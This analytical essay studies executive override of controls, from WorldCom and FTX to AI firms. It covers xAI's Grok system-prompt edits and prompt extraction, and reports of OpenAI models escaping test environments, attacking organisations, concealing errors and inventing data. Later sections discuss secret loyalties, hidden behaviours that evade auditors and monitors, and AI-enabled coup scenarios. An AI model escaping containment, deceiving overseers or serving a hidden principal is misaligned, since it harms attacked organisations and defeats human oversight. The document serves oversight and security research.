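The pattern is fairly stable. In the previous edition, owners and executives accounted for 19% of cases, with a median loss of $500,000, according to ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024).

Part of the gap in losses comes from how the survey measures them. When accounts are falsified, the ACFE counts the whole misstatement as the loss, even though the company may not have lost that much. Such cases made up 6% of the sample but 20% of the cases involving people in executive and upper management departments. Executives also control larger budgets, so they can steal more even when controls are equally good. A typical executive's fraud went undetected almost three times as long as an employee's. This is better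 evidence of weak control at the top than the losses are, because duration depends less directly on the size of the budget.

Investigators named override of existing controls as the main weakness in about a fifth of cases at every level, from employees to owners. If override were mainly a technique of executives, that figure should rise with rank. But the survey allowed only one main weakness per case, and a case where an executive prevented a control from being set up would count as "lack of internal controls", the most common answer at all three levels. In another fifth of executives' cases, investigators blamed a poor tone at the top. The survey therefore can't isolate the effect of executive authority.

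Both samples contain only frauds that somebody detected. The ACFE accepted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who committed the fraud, so an inquiry that an executive shut down halfway would not qualify. Also, 59% of the respondents were in-house examiners, and few companies assign an in-house examiner to investigate the chief executive. If frauds by owners and executives are harder to detect, their true share is higher than 16%. For illustration, if investigators caught half of all frauds by other staff but only a fifth of those by owners and executives, the 16% in the sample would correspond to about 32% of all frauds. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the size of the correction is a guess.

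Surveys of internal auditors, the employees who check a company's own controls, partly avoid this problem because they also record attempts at concealment that never became public. *Ethics and Pressure* reports on a worldwide survey that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) ran in 2015. Of about 10,000 respondents, 23% said that someone had directed them at least once to suppress or significantly change a valid finding, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Among chief audit executives, who run internal audit departments, the figure was 29%. Those who had felt pressure most often named the chief executive as a source (38%), followed by operations managers (25%) and the chief financial officer (24%), while 12% named the board.

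A separate study for the IIA's research foundation found an even higher rate in North America. The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) reports that nearly 55% of chief audit executives had at some point been directed to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% had been directed to stay out of high-risk areas. The sample was small (494 people, according to the Journal of Accountancy), and the two surveys worded their questions differently, so neither survey gives a reliable rate for companies in general.

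Most of this pressure had nothing to do with crime. In the worldwide survey, at least 70% of those who described the disputed finding said it would have reflected badly on operational managers. The IIA acknowledges that some of the disputes were probably honest disagreements, and the auditors themselves judged which findings were valid. But an executive can use the same methods to hide a serious offence as to avoid embarrassment. When auditors resisted pressure, the consequence they reported most often was being left out of meetings, which few outsiders would notice.

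### WorldCom: the accountants who booked the entries

WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, collapsed in 2002 after one of the largest accounting frauds in history. Its board appointed three new directors to investigate. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) identified more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries made from 1999 to 2002. The directors couldn't interview chief executive Bernard Ebbers, chief financial officer Scott Sullivan or controller David Myers, so they reconstructed events from documents and other employees' accounts.

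Most of the false entries concerned line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data, which made up about half of WorldCom's expenses. Ebbers had promised investors rapid growth. To make the company look healthy, the finance department reported line costs at about 42% of revenue when they were typically above 50%. In 1999 and 2000 it did this by drawing down about $3.3 billion from accruals, the sums set aside for bills yet to arrive. When the large accruals ran out, Sullivan had staff record line costs as assets, so that the company could spread them over later years instead of deducting them from profit at once. In the second quarter of 2001, reclassifying $560 million turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a profit of $159 million.

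Sullivan's orders went through Myers and Buford Yates, the director of general accounting, to the accountants who typed in the entries. The accountants routinely accepted a senior manager's spoken or emailed instruction as support for an entry worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Other departments then had to adjust their records to match, so knowledge of the entries spread well beyond the people who had ordered them.

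Some employees refused to make entries, which made the fraud more awkward for the executives but didn't end it. An analyst in property accounting wouldn't assign one of the amounts to specific assets, and she objected when her managers looked for another analyst to do it. Nobody else in the group was willing, so her supervisor did it himself. When a senior employee at UUNET, a WorldCom business, declined to reduce line costs without support, Myers threatened to fly in from Mississippi and book the entry himself. A few people also complained outside their chain of command. In 2000, British staff told Andersen's UK team that US finance managers had instructed them to release $33.6 million of accruals, but Andersen's American auditors apparently accepted senior management's explanation. Human Resources received two complaints about unethical accounting, but the company acted on neither, and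 both employees left soon afterwards. Others kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, and some saw no point in going to Internal Audit because it reported to Sullivan.

The executives also restricted what auditors could see. In July 2001, after Internal Audit had begun a review of line costs, Myers told the employee in charge of security for the accounting system to keep the internal auditors out of the area that showed corporate adjustments, and the employee complied. WorldCom staff repeatedly refused to give the outside auditors, Arthur Andersen, access to the computerised general ledger, and gave them altered revenue reports. Andersen didn't tell the audit committee about the obstruction.

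Internal Audit came close to finding the fraud in late 2001. A chart prepared for one of its reviews showed $2.3 billion of capital spending under the heading "Corporate", about a third of the company's total, and an audit manager asked what it was for. The final report put the figure at $174 million, which, according to a footnote, excluded line costs and some other items. The review covered operations rather than the financial statements, and one employee told the investigators that the team hadn't wanted to be seen digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

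Ebbers resigned in April 2002. The next month Cynthia Cooper, the head of Internal Audit, brought forward a follow-up review of capital spending. On 29 May a manager told her team that part of a discrepancy came from "prepaid capacity", a term the auditors had apparently never heard. Myers sent emails discouraging the review and Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone it, but she continued. Her colleague Gene Morse got into the journal-entry system and quickly found the first entry, which stood out because it was a huge round number.

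On 17 June Cooper and another auditor questioned Betty Vinson, an accountant who had made one of the entries. She said she didn't know what it was for. Yates, whom they saw next, said the same, and then Myers admitted he had no support for the entries. Cooper had already warned a director, Max Bobbitt, and a partner at KPMG, which had replaced Andersen. Sullivan asked Bobbitt to delay telling the audit committee, and Bobbitt refused. The company fired Sullivan and announced the false entries on 25 June, less than four weeks after Cooper's team first heard of prepaid capacity. A jury convicted Ebbers of fraud in 2005.

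The speed of those last weeks suggests that the board had enough power to stop the fraud but didn't know about it. The entries were large, round, unsupported and posted after the quarter had closed, all features that auditors now look for. Robert Pierson, a manager in operations, found them within minutes of getting full access to the accounting system for another project. But they had gone on for three years, and Cooper's team exposed them only after the chief executive had left and new outside auditors had arrived. It is hard to know whether her review would have succeeded a year earlier.

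### FTX: an exemption written into the software

WorldCom's executives needed accountants to make new entries every quarter. But at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022, much of the fraud was carried out through a few lines of code. FTX's founder and chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was an FTX customer.

An ordinary customer could borrow on FTX only against sufficient collateral. If the collateral lost too much value, software automatically sold the customer's holdings to repay the loan. In complaints filed in December 2022, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) alleged that Alameda was exempt from this automatic selling and had a virtually unlimited line of credit funded by other customers' deposits. The CFTC described a setting in the code that let Alameda's account fall below zero.

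Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and ran its technology, testified at Sam Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023. He said Bankman-Fried had told him and Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, to add a setting that let Alameda's account balance fall below zero. Prosecutors showed that the setting, called "allow negative" in the code, dated from July 2019, and that on the same day Bankman-Fried had told the public that Alameda's account was like everyone else's. Alameda's credit limit eventually reached $65 billion, far more than any other customer's. Wang also testified that FTX's website displayed a made-up figure for an insurance fund meant to protect customers. The code generated it by multiplying trading volume by a random number, without reference to the money in any fund.

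Wang said he once noticed that Alameda owed more than FTX's total revenue, which was supposed to be the most Alameda could take. He raised this with Bankman-Fried, who answered that Alameda's holdings of FTX's own digital token should count as well. Wang accepted the explanation because he trusted Bankman-Fried's judgement.

Bankman-Fried, by contrast, testified that a software fault had once nearly forced the sale of Alameda's positions, which could have been disastrous for the exchange, and that he had asked for a safeguard without knowing the details of what Wang and Singh built. Wang and Singh had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with prosecutors, hoping for lighter sentences, which gave them a reason to blame him. The jury still convicted him on all seven counts, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

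Even if his explanation was false, it might well have persuaded an engineer who heard no other reason to write the code, because protecting an exchange's main trading partner from a software fault is a legitimate reason for an exception. But the exception didn't expire, and FTX didn't disclose it to the customers whose money was at risk. The software applied it automatically, so clerks and accountants had no chance to refuse individual withdrawals.

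No internal check exposed the arrangement. In early November 2022 a news site published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which consisted largely of FTX's own token. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX was about $8 billion short. It stopped withdrawals within a week and then filed for bankruptcy.

### Accounts leave a trail that models may not

An engineer at an AI company whose chief executive asks for an unusual change to a training run is in much the same position as Vinson. Both can see that the order comes from the top but can't easily check the reason for it. The engineer may be worse off, because AI companies have no rules on improper changes to a model's training data that are as settled as accounting's detailed rules on proper entries. Many of WorldCom's accountants knew that their entries were wrong.

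The methods for discovering fraud are much harder to transfer, because money has to come from somewhere and go somewhere, and the people at the other end keep their own records. WorldCom had told analysts to expect about $5 billion of capital spending in 2002, while the departments that did nearly all the buying had a budget of $2.4 billion. Cooper's team was trying to reconcile a $3 billion difference of this kind when it found the false entries. Suppliers may also have noticed the mismatch. According to Beresford and colleagues, sales representatives from the equipment maker Nortel complained that they weren't getting their fair share of WorldCom's spending. At FTX, customers tested whether the company had their money by asking for it back.

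Auditors can check a company's accounts against records held by its banks and suppliers, but those parties hold no record of how an AI model ought to behave. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterwards. Tampering with the training data changes the weights, but so does honest retraining. Prosecutors could show FTX's exemption to a jury because it was a readable instruction in a dated file. A secret loyalty created through training would be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way, and it might affect the model's behavior only in rare circumstances.

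One partial substitute is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a company computes from a file and that changes if even one number in the file does. An outsider can compare fingerprints to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed its safety tests. But this doesn't help if someone tampered with the model before the tests and the tests missed it.

Computing power can be checked more like money, because training uses chips and electricity that somebody has to pay for. An outsider with the cloud provider's bills could check whether the hours billed match the training runs the company has declared. A large secret run would show up as unexplained hours, but a small adjustment to an existing model, or an afternoon's use of a helpful-only version, would probably be indistinguishable from ordinary use.

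Auditors could adapt the journal-entry test to AI companies by taking the full log of permission grants, training jobs and configuration changes and picking out those with an unusual author, an odd hour or no stated reason. AI companies might even keep better records than WorldCom, where investigators found accounting papers spilling out of boxes on a storage-room floor. But the test would depend on a complete log, and WorldCom's executives defeated their auditors by denying them access to the ledger. A suspicious training job also has no equivalent of the invoice that an accountant can check a suspicious journal entry against.

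An executive who copies a model's weights may need to act only once, whereas accounting fraud usually has to continue because each quarter's false profit makes the next quarter's target harder to reach. Myers told Cooper that the fraud had been difficult to stop. Every new entry gives auditors and colleagues another chance to notice, yet the executive frauds in the ACFE survey typically lasted 23 months. Late discovery is a more serious problem when a model is stolen, because the company has no reliable way to make sure every copy is gone. Stolen money can sometimes be paid back, although 56% of the organisations in the survey recovered nothing.

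## Cases at AI and technology companies

Outsiders learn how AI companies' leaders treat internal controls mostly from visible mistakes, leaks and lawsuits. The best-documented episodes come from xAI, Twitter and OpenAI. Elon Musk ran xAI and Twitter during the episodes there, so those cases may reveal more about him than about the industry.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In February 2025 a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print the instructions it was following. They included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who led xAI's engineering, confirmed the change, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.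 He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out.

xAI already had a control that should have caught the edit. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed it. The company didn't name the employee, so outsiders have only his word for who made the change and why. If his account is right, an employee altered the product in the owner's favour without any order, and the reviewers didn't stop it. They might have been more alert to an edit that made Musk look worse.

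In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that somebody modified the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI called the modification unauthorised and said it "circumvented" the existing code review for prompt changes. According to the journalist Matt Gonzales, the company responded by announcing that it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, make code review stricter and monitor Grok around the clock.

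xAI didn't disclose who was responsible or, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out, what had happened to them. Musk had spoken publicly about the treatment of white farmers in South Africa, and some people suspected him. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says that questions about political meddling by Musk or his lieutenants began soon after Grok's launch. It adds that Grok has often contradicted his views, for example on immigration. Nobody has produced evidence that he ordered the change in February or the one in May.

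Other changes to the prompt were deliberate company policy. In June 2025, after a user complained about Grok's answer on political violence in the United States, Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July the prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok soon praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction, then restored it on 15 July.

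The New York Times later measured the effect of such edits by running Grok with its old system prompts and asking it 41 political questions from a research centre at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, by 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, answered much more neutrally. The timing doesn't prove that Musk chose the wording, but xAI made the changes after he had publicly promised one.

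Also in July, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes paying for an account and asking for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model's visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and US immigration, but none when a user asked for the best type of mango.

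Willison had Grok print its system prompt and search-tool instructions. The search instructions did not mention Musk, and the prompt contained no instruction to consult him. His best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and so used Musk's views as a guide when asked for its own. Grok's responses to small changes in wording supported this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. In another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended the behaviour.

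xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company had also said that a fix to the underlying model was on the way. Anyone could read the new line, but outsiders have no comparable way to inspect a change to the model itself.

### Whether xAI's review binds its owner

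The stricter review that xAI promised in May was meant to stop employees from changing the prompt without approval. Musk could follow that rule and still add an instruction to Grok's prompt by having one employee write it and another approve it. None of the three remedies creates a reviewer who could reject his request and whom he couldn't fire.

A reviewer could still refuse on principle, but former employees' accounts suggest that this would be hard at xAI. According to The Decoder, one told The Verge that the company had "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk had pushed to make the model less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which the engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems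 to its leadership. The first account is anonymous, the second is an untested claim by someone suing the company, and neither directly concerns the review of prompts.

Publishing the prompts does more to restrain an owner, because people outside the company can see an instruction regardless of who ordered it and test its effects, as the Times did. But they can only object, and the instruction to be politically incorrect returned within days of the outcry over Hitler. xAI can also stop publishing the prompts at any time. Readers can ask Grok to print its instructions to check that the published prompt is the one in use, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt isn't fully reliable.

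### A multiplier for one account at Twitter

In February 2023, Twitter's engineers reportedly wrote an exception for Elon Musk into the company's software on his orders. On the night of the Super Bowl, a post by President Joe Biden got nearly 29 million views, while a similar one by Musk got about 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on interviews and internal documents, Musk flew back to California that night to demand an explanation. At 2:36 on Monday morning, his cousin James Musk sent engineers an urgent request for help, and about 80 people eventually worked on the problem.

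Twitter's ranking system had filters that chose which posts to show and rules that kept any one account from flooding the main feed. Platformer reported that by Monday afternoon, engineers had deployed code that let all of Musk's posts bypass both and multiplied their ranking score by 1,000. Twitter internally called this a "power user multiplier", though it applied only to his account. FTX's "allow negative" setting similarly exempted a single favoured account from a rule in the code. Platformer reported the next day that the boost was still in place at a lower level.

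Musk may have had a legitimate complaint, since some engineers estimated that his posts were appearing only about half as often as the ranking system should have shown them. Correcting such a fault is ordinary maintenance, but boosting one account far above all others goes well beyond that. The engineers had little freedom to argue for a narrower fix. Musk's deputies had told them they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem, and Musk had recently fired a senior engineer who told him that public interest in him was declining.

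Musk disputes the story. He called the article "bogus", said a review of six months of views and likes showed no abnormal boost, and mentioned only a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as other posts. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he threatened legal action against the person he took to be the source. The reporters, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, answered that his claim was completely false and stood by their work. Many users did see an unusual number of his posts on the Monday. The bug could explain some of that, but not code written for his account alone, which Platformer's sources described in detail.

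If Platformer's account is right, dozens of engineers knew what they were working on and none of them stopped it, but the news reached the public by Tuesday. The stakes were low, because promoting the owner's posts annoyed users but broke no obvious law. The case is therefore a poor guide to what engineers would do if a chief executive ordered something plainly criminal.

### OpenAI and the warnings about monitoring

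At OpenAI, the dispute was about how much control to have in the first place. On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the report, which also appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures in response.

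OpenAI's models later broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with other organisations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a longer summary of the Times' reporting, reports about twelve incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into organisations or tried to. The targets included US government agencies' websites. The models also concealed errors, invented data and moved files onto the open internet without permission, and nobody had instructed them to do any of this.

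Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many everyday security decisions, while chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved. Stuckey ran security and was also one of the people who heard complaints about it. When researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model, Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that the lengths they had gone to were sad. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

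OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and immediately acts on flaws that outside researchers find. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety practices faster, and said it had slowed some development and was changing how it secured research and testing. Spokeswoman Elana Widmann, asked separately about years of staff complaints, told AsiaOne that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states, and that its recent actions showed that the programme was working.

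OpenAI's conduct in late September supports part of that reply. The company disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a later review had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. It paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. Executives were evidently able to put a warning ahead of a release date, but they did so after the attacks, when caution had become much easier to justify.

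It is harder to say whether following the two employees' advice would have prevented the attacks. Monitoring detects an escape but doesn't by itself contain it, and the published accounts don't establish that the tests the employees worried about were the ones that went wrong. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes, so OpenAI's decision can't be the whole explanation. The warning also looks more convincing in hindsight, because executives at a large company hear many requests for more time and more checks, and reporters have little reason to write about the ones that proved unnecessary. Still, better monitoring would probably have revealed the internet access sooner.

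Setting the pace of testing and the amount of monitoring is part of an executive's job, so no one at OpenAI had to bypass a control, hide anything or give an improper order. Most companies would regard this exchange as routine. The employees sent the relevant information to the right people but had no power to delay the tests. Competition also pushes leaders towards speed. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne.

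### No documented case of a covert loyalty

These episodes are good evidence that leaders configure controls, and the Twitter reports are fairly good evidence that one leader had his staff write an exception for him. There is no documented case of a leader at an AI company secretly training a model to serve himself, which would be much more serious.

Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions come closest to a secret loyalty. In arguing that the threat should be studied, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views on some politically sensitive questions, which fits Grok 4. But the behaviour was hardly secret, since users could read the searches in the model's reasoning, and xAI said it was unwanted. There is also no evidence that anyone added it deliberately.

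If Willison's guess is right, a model can come to defer to its owner without anyone intending it. A company that deliberately trained its model to defer could then give the same innocent explanation, and outsiders who saw only the model's answers would struggle to tell which had happened. They would need to know what went into the training and who chose it. xAI released Grok 4 without even a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and testing.

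The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Users found out that Grok's instructions had been altered because they could read the instructions or because its answers were bizarre. Twitter's users could see Musk's posts filling their feeds, and OpenAI's models attacked other organisations' computers. A rarely triggered loyalty might leave no such sign, and a few trusted engineers would be less likely to leak than the roughly 80 people who worked on Twitter's project.

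## What changes when AI systems replace the staff who could refuse

Executives at WorldCom, FTX and Twitter needed employees to carry out their orders. A WorldCom analyst refused to process one of the false entries, FTX's engineers testified against their chief executive, and people inside Twitter told reporters about Musk's multiplier by the next day. These employees didn't prevent what the executives did, but they made it harder to hide. Leaders of AI companies may eventually not need such employees, because the companies' own AI systems can do much of the staff's work.

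### The argument from obedient AI

*AI-enabled coups* (April 2025) starts from the fact that rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been "a crucial check on power". A leader whose workforce consists of obedient AI systems no longer has to win anyone's support. The paper is mainly about the overthrow of governments, but the first steps it describes take place inside an AI company.

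Those steps can look ordinary. In one scenario, a leading company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal, and these could include an order to make the next model secretly loyal to someone. Management may have no bad intentions, and it has bypassed no control by choosing the more obedient system.

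In the main scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's human researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. No other human takes part, so nobody can refuse or warn the board. The loyal models then help design their successors and pass the loyalty on. Eventually the armed forces buy systems built on these models. Military testers fail to detect the loyalty, perhaps because they have weaker AI than the company or can't see enough of the training data.

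The motive needn't be greed. In a fictional scenario set in 2030, the scientist Nathan Reeves runs a single US government project. He makes its models loyal to himself because he fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons.

Such a leader would also benefit from exclusive access to the most dangerous models. *AI-enabled coups* predicts that companies will restrict these models to fewer and fewer employees, which is sensible security. But a chief executive could still demand unmonitored use of them, arguing that monitoring slows work or creates legal risk. If AI systems also take over the research, only a few senior people may know what the newest models can do.

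The full scenario assumes that AI outperforms top human experts in the relevant fields and that armed forces rely on autonomous weapons. The AI systems of April 2025 were well short of that level of ability. The scenario is also much less likely if several companies have similar models and can check one another. In 2025, training a secret loyalty into a prominent model took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

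Employees' ability to check leadership can weaken long before AI replaces all of them. Suppose an improper project needs twenty engineers, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it to someone who can act. The chance that at least one does is about 33%. If AI systems do most of the work and the project needs only two engineers, that chance falls to about 4%, even though each engineer is as likely to report it as before.

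### Secret loyalties and the evidence for them

A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls that actor the principal, whereas in the economist Tirole's model the principal is the person being deceived. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions don't meet the definition if, as xAI said, nobody intended them.

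Secrecy matters because people can respond to a loyalty only if they know about it. If a company publishes rules that require its model to favour the company, customers can leave, journalists can complain and legislators can act. The paper accepts that such pressure may be enough for open loyalties. It argues that because hidden loyalties are meant to avoid that scrutiny, they need technical defences.

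Secret loyalties differ in when they take effect and what they make the model do. A model with a narrow loyalty might give one fixed recommendation whenever a user asks about a certain merger. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and choose its own methods. A broad loyalty could do far more damage, but it would also give observers more chances to notice a pattern.

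In 2026 Lamerton and Roger trained narrow hidden loyalties into versions of Qwen-2.5, which anyone can download, so that the models favoured a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who examined the models from the outside, with roughly the access and information that real auditors might have, could not tell them apart from unaltered models. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that some hidden behaviours survive safety training.

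These results are good evidence that questioning a model isn't enough to rule out a hidden loyalty. They are much weaker evidence that a chief executive could carry out the scenario in *AI-enabled coups*. Qwen-2.5 is far less capable than the leading models of 2026, and when the results came out it was still unclear whether current methods could produce a broad loyalty. The auditors also tested the model only from the outside. Examining a model's internal workings might reveal that it gives one person's wishes special weight. This may be difficult too, because any well-informed model contains a lot of information about its maker's chief executive, which may be hard to distinguish from loyalty.

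### What a dangerous loyalty would require

A secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if the training produces the loyalty the principal wanted, the model can hide it, and the model is capable and well placed enough to act on it.

Training often has side effects. In one experiment, researchers trained models only on insecure code, and the models began to endorse violence and say that AIs should enslave humans. Training a model to favour one dictator might likewise make it favour dictators in general, which users would soon notice. But the narrow loyalties that researchers have built so far had no such broader effects, so developers may already be close to being able to train a loyalty without side effects that expose it.

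It is less clear that a model could keep the secret. A human spy can think in private and meet an accomplice unobserved, but an AI developer can read much of the reasoning its model writes out and close off channels the model might use to communicate secretly. Companies also keep updating their leading models after release, and the later training might erase the loyalty. A much more capable model might still get past these obstacles, particularly if the people in charge of monitoring don't want to find anything.

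The last condition probably depends on automated AI research. A model that can train its successor can pass on its loyalty without further help from its principal. Superhuman persuasion or control over large numbers of robots might also be enough, but the first is speculative and the second may take a long time.

Defenders have some advantages against secret loyalties that they lack against misaligned AI, meaning AI with harmful goals that nobody intended. A secret loyalty has a human beneficiary, and the list of plausible beneficiaries is short. It might contain about 25 high-priority names, mostly senior officials and AI executives, or 500 to 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training systems. Testers can check for loyalty to each person by name, whereas nobody can list all the ways a model might be misaligned. The chief executive would be near the top of the list, and outsiders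 with access to the model could run the test without the company's help. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest simple questions would not be enough.

Someone who orders a loyalty built into an AI system has to explain what they want. If AI systems do the technical work, the order will probably be a written message in ordinary language, which is much easier to monitor than the output of thousands of AI agents. That message could be better evidence than the spoken instructions that WorldCom's accountants accepted. But the advantage disappears if the chief executive's conversations with the AI systems aren't logged, or if only the chief executive's subordinates can read the logs.

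A government that suspects one company's model can give the same work to rival companies' models and compare the results, because those models are unlikely to all be loyal to the same person. By contrast, misaligned models might all fail in the same way, because their makers face the same technical problem. Comparison is especially useful against a company's leadership, since a chief executive can't retrain a competitor's model. It becomes much less useful if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can check its model's work.

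Defenders can also create a loyalty in an AI system themselves and study the traces it leaves. This may or may not produce a reliable detection method, and it works best when the defenders have at least as much skill and computing power as the attacker. A security team meets that condition against a rogue engineer, but outside investigators rarely meet it against the company's leadership.

Finally, exposing one loyalty can stop the person behind it from trying again, whereas catching one misaligned model doesn't prevent the next from turning out the same way. If an engineer is responsible, the company can fire them and prosecutors can charge them. If the chief executive is responsible, someone must have the power to dismiss or prosecute them.

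### How close companies are to automating research

The best evidence on how far AI has taken over research comes from Anthropic, where METR studied internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and thought the main reason was help from AI.

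The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

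Leadership can see AI progress accelerating before the public can, because it has access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the thezvi blog, that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.)

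Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company can meet this threshold either by having a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or through a doubling in the pace of progress, observed or expected, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for pace. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

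Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. There is still good reason to count expectations, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Earlier signs were ambiguous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that figures in the private version of the report implied a speed-up of 1.97, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

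Replacing staff matters more to the argument about refusal than pace does, and Anthropic is further from replacing staff. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's researchers. METR likewise understood that AI could not yet do major work on the central parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

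Staff are nevertheless getting far more done with AI. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts from the fact that progress comes from computing power as well as from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. New methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If *L* is labour, *E* is computing power for experiments and both matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

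√(*L* × *E*)

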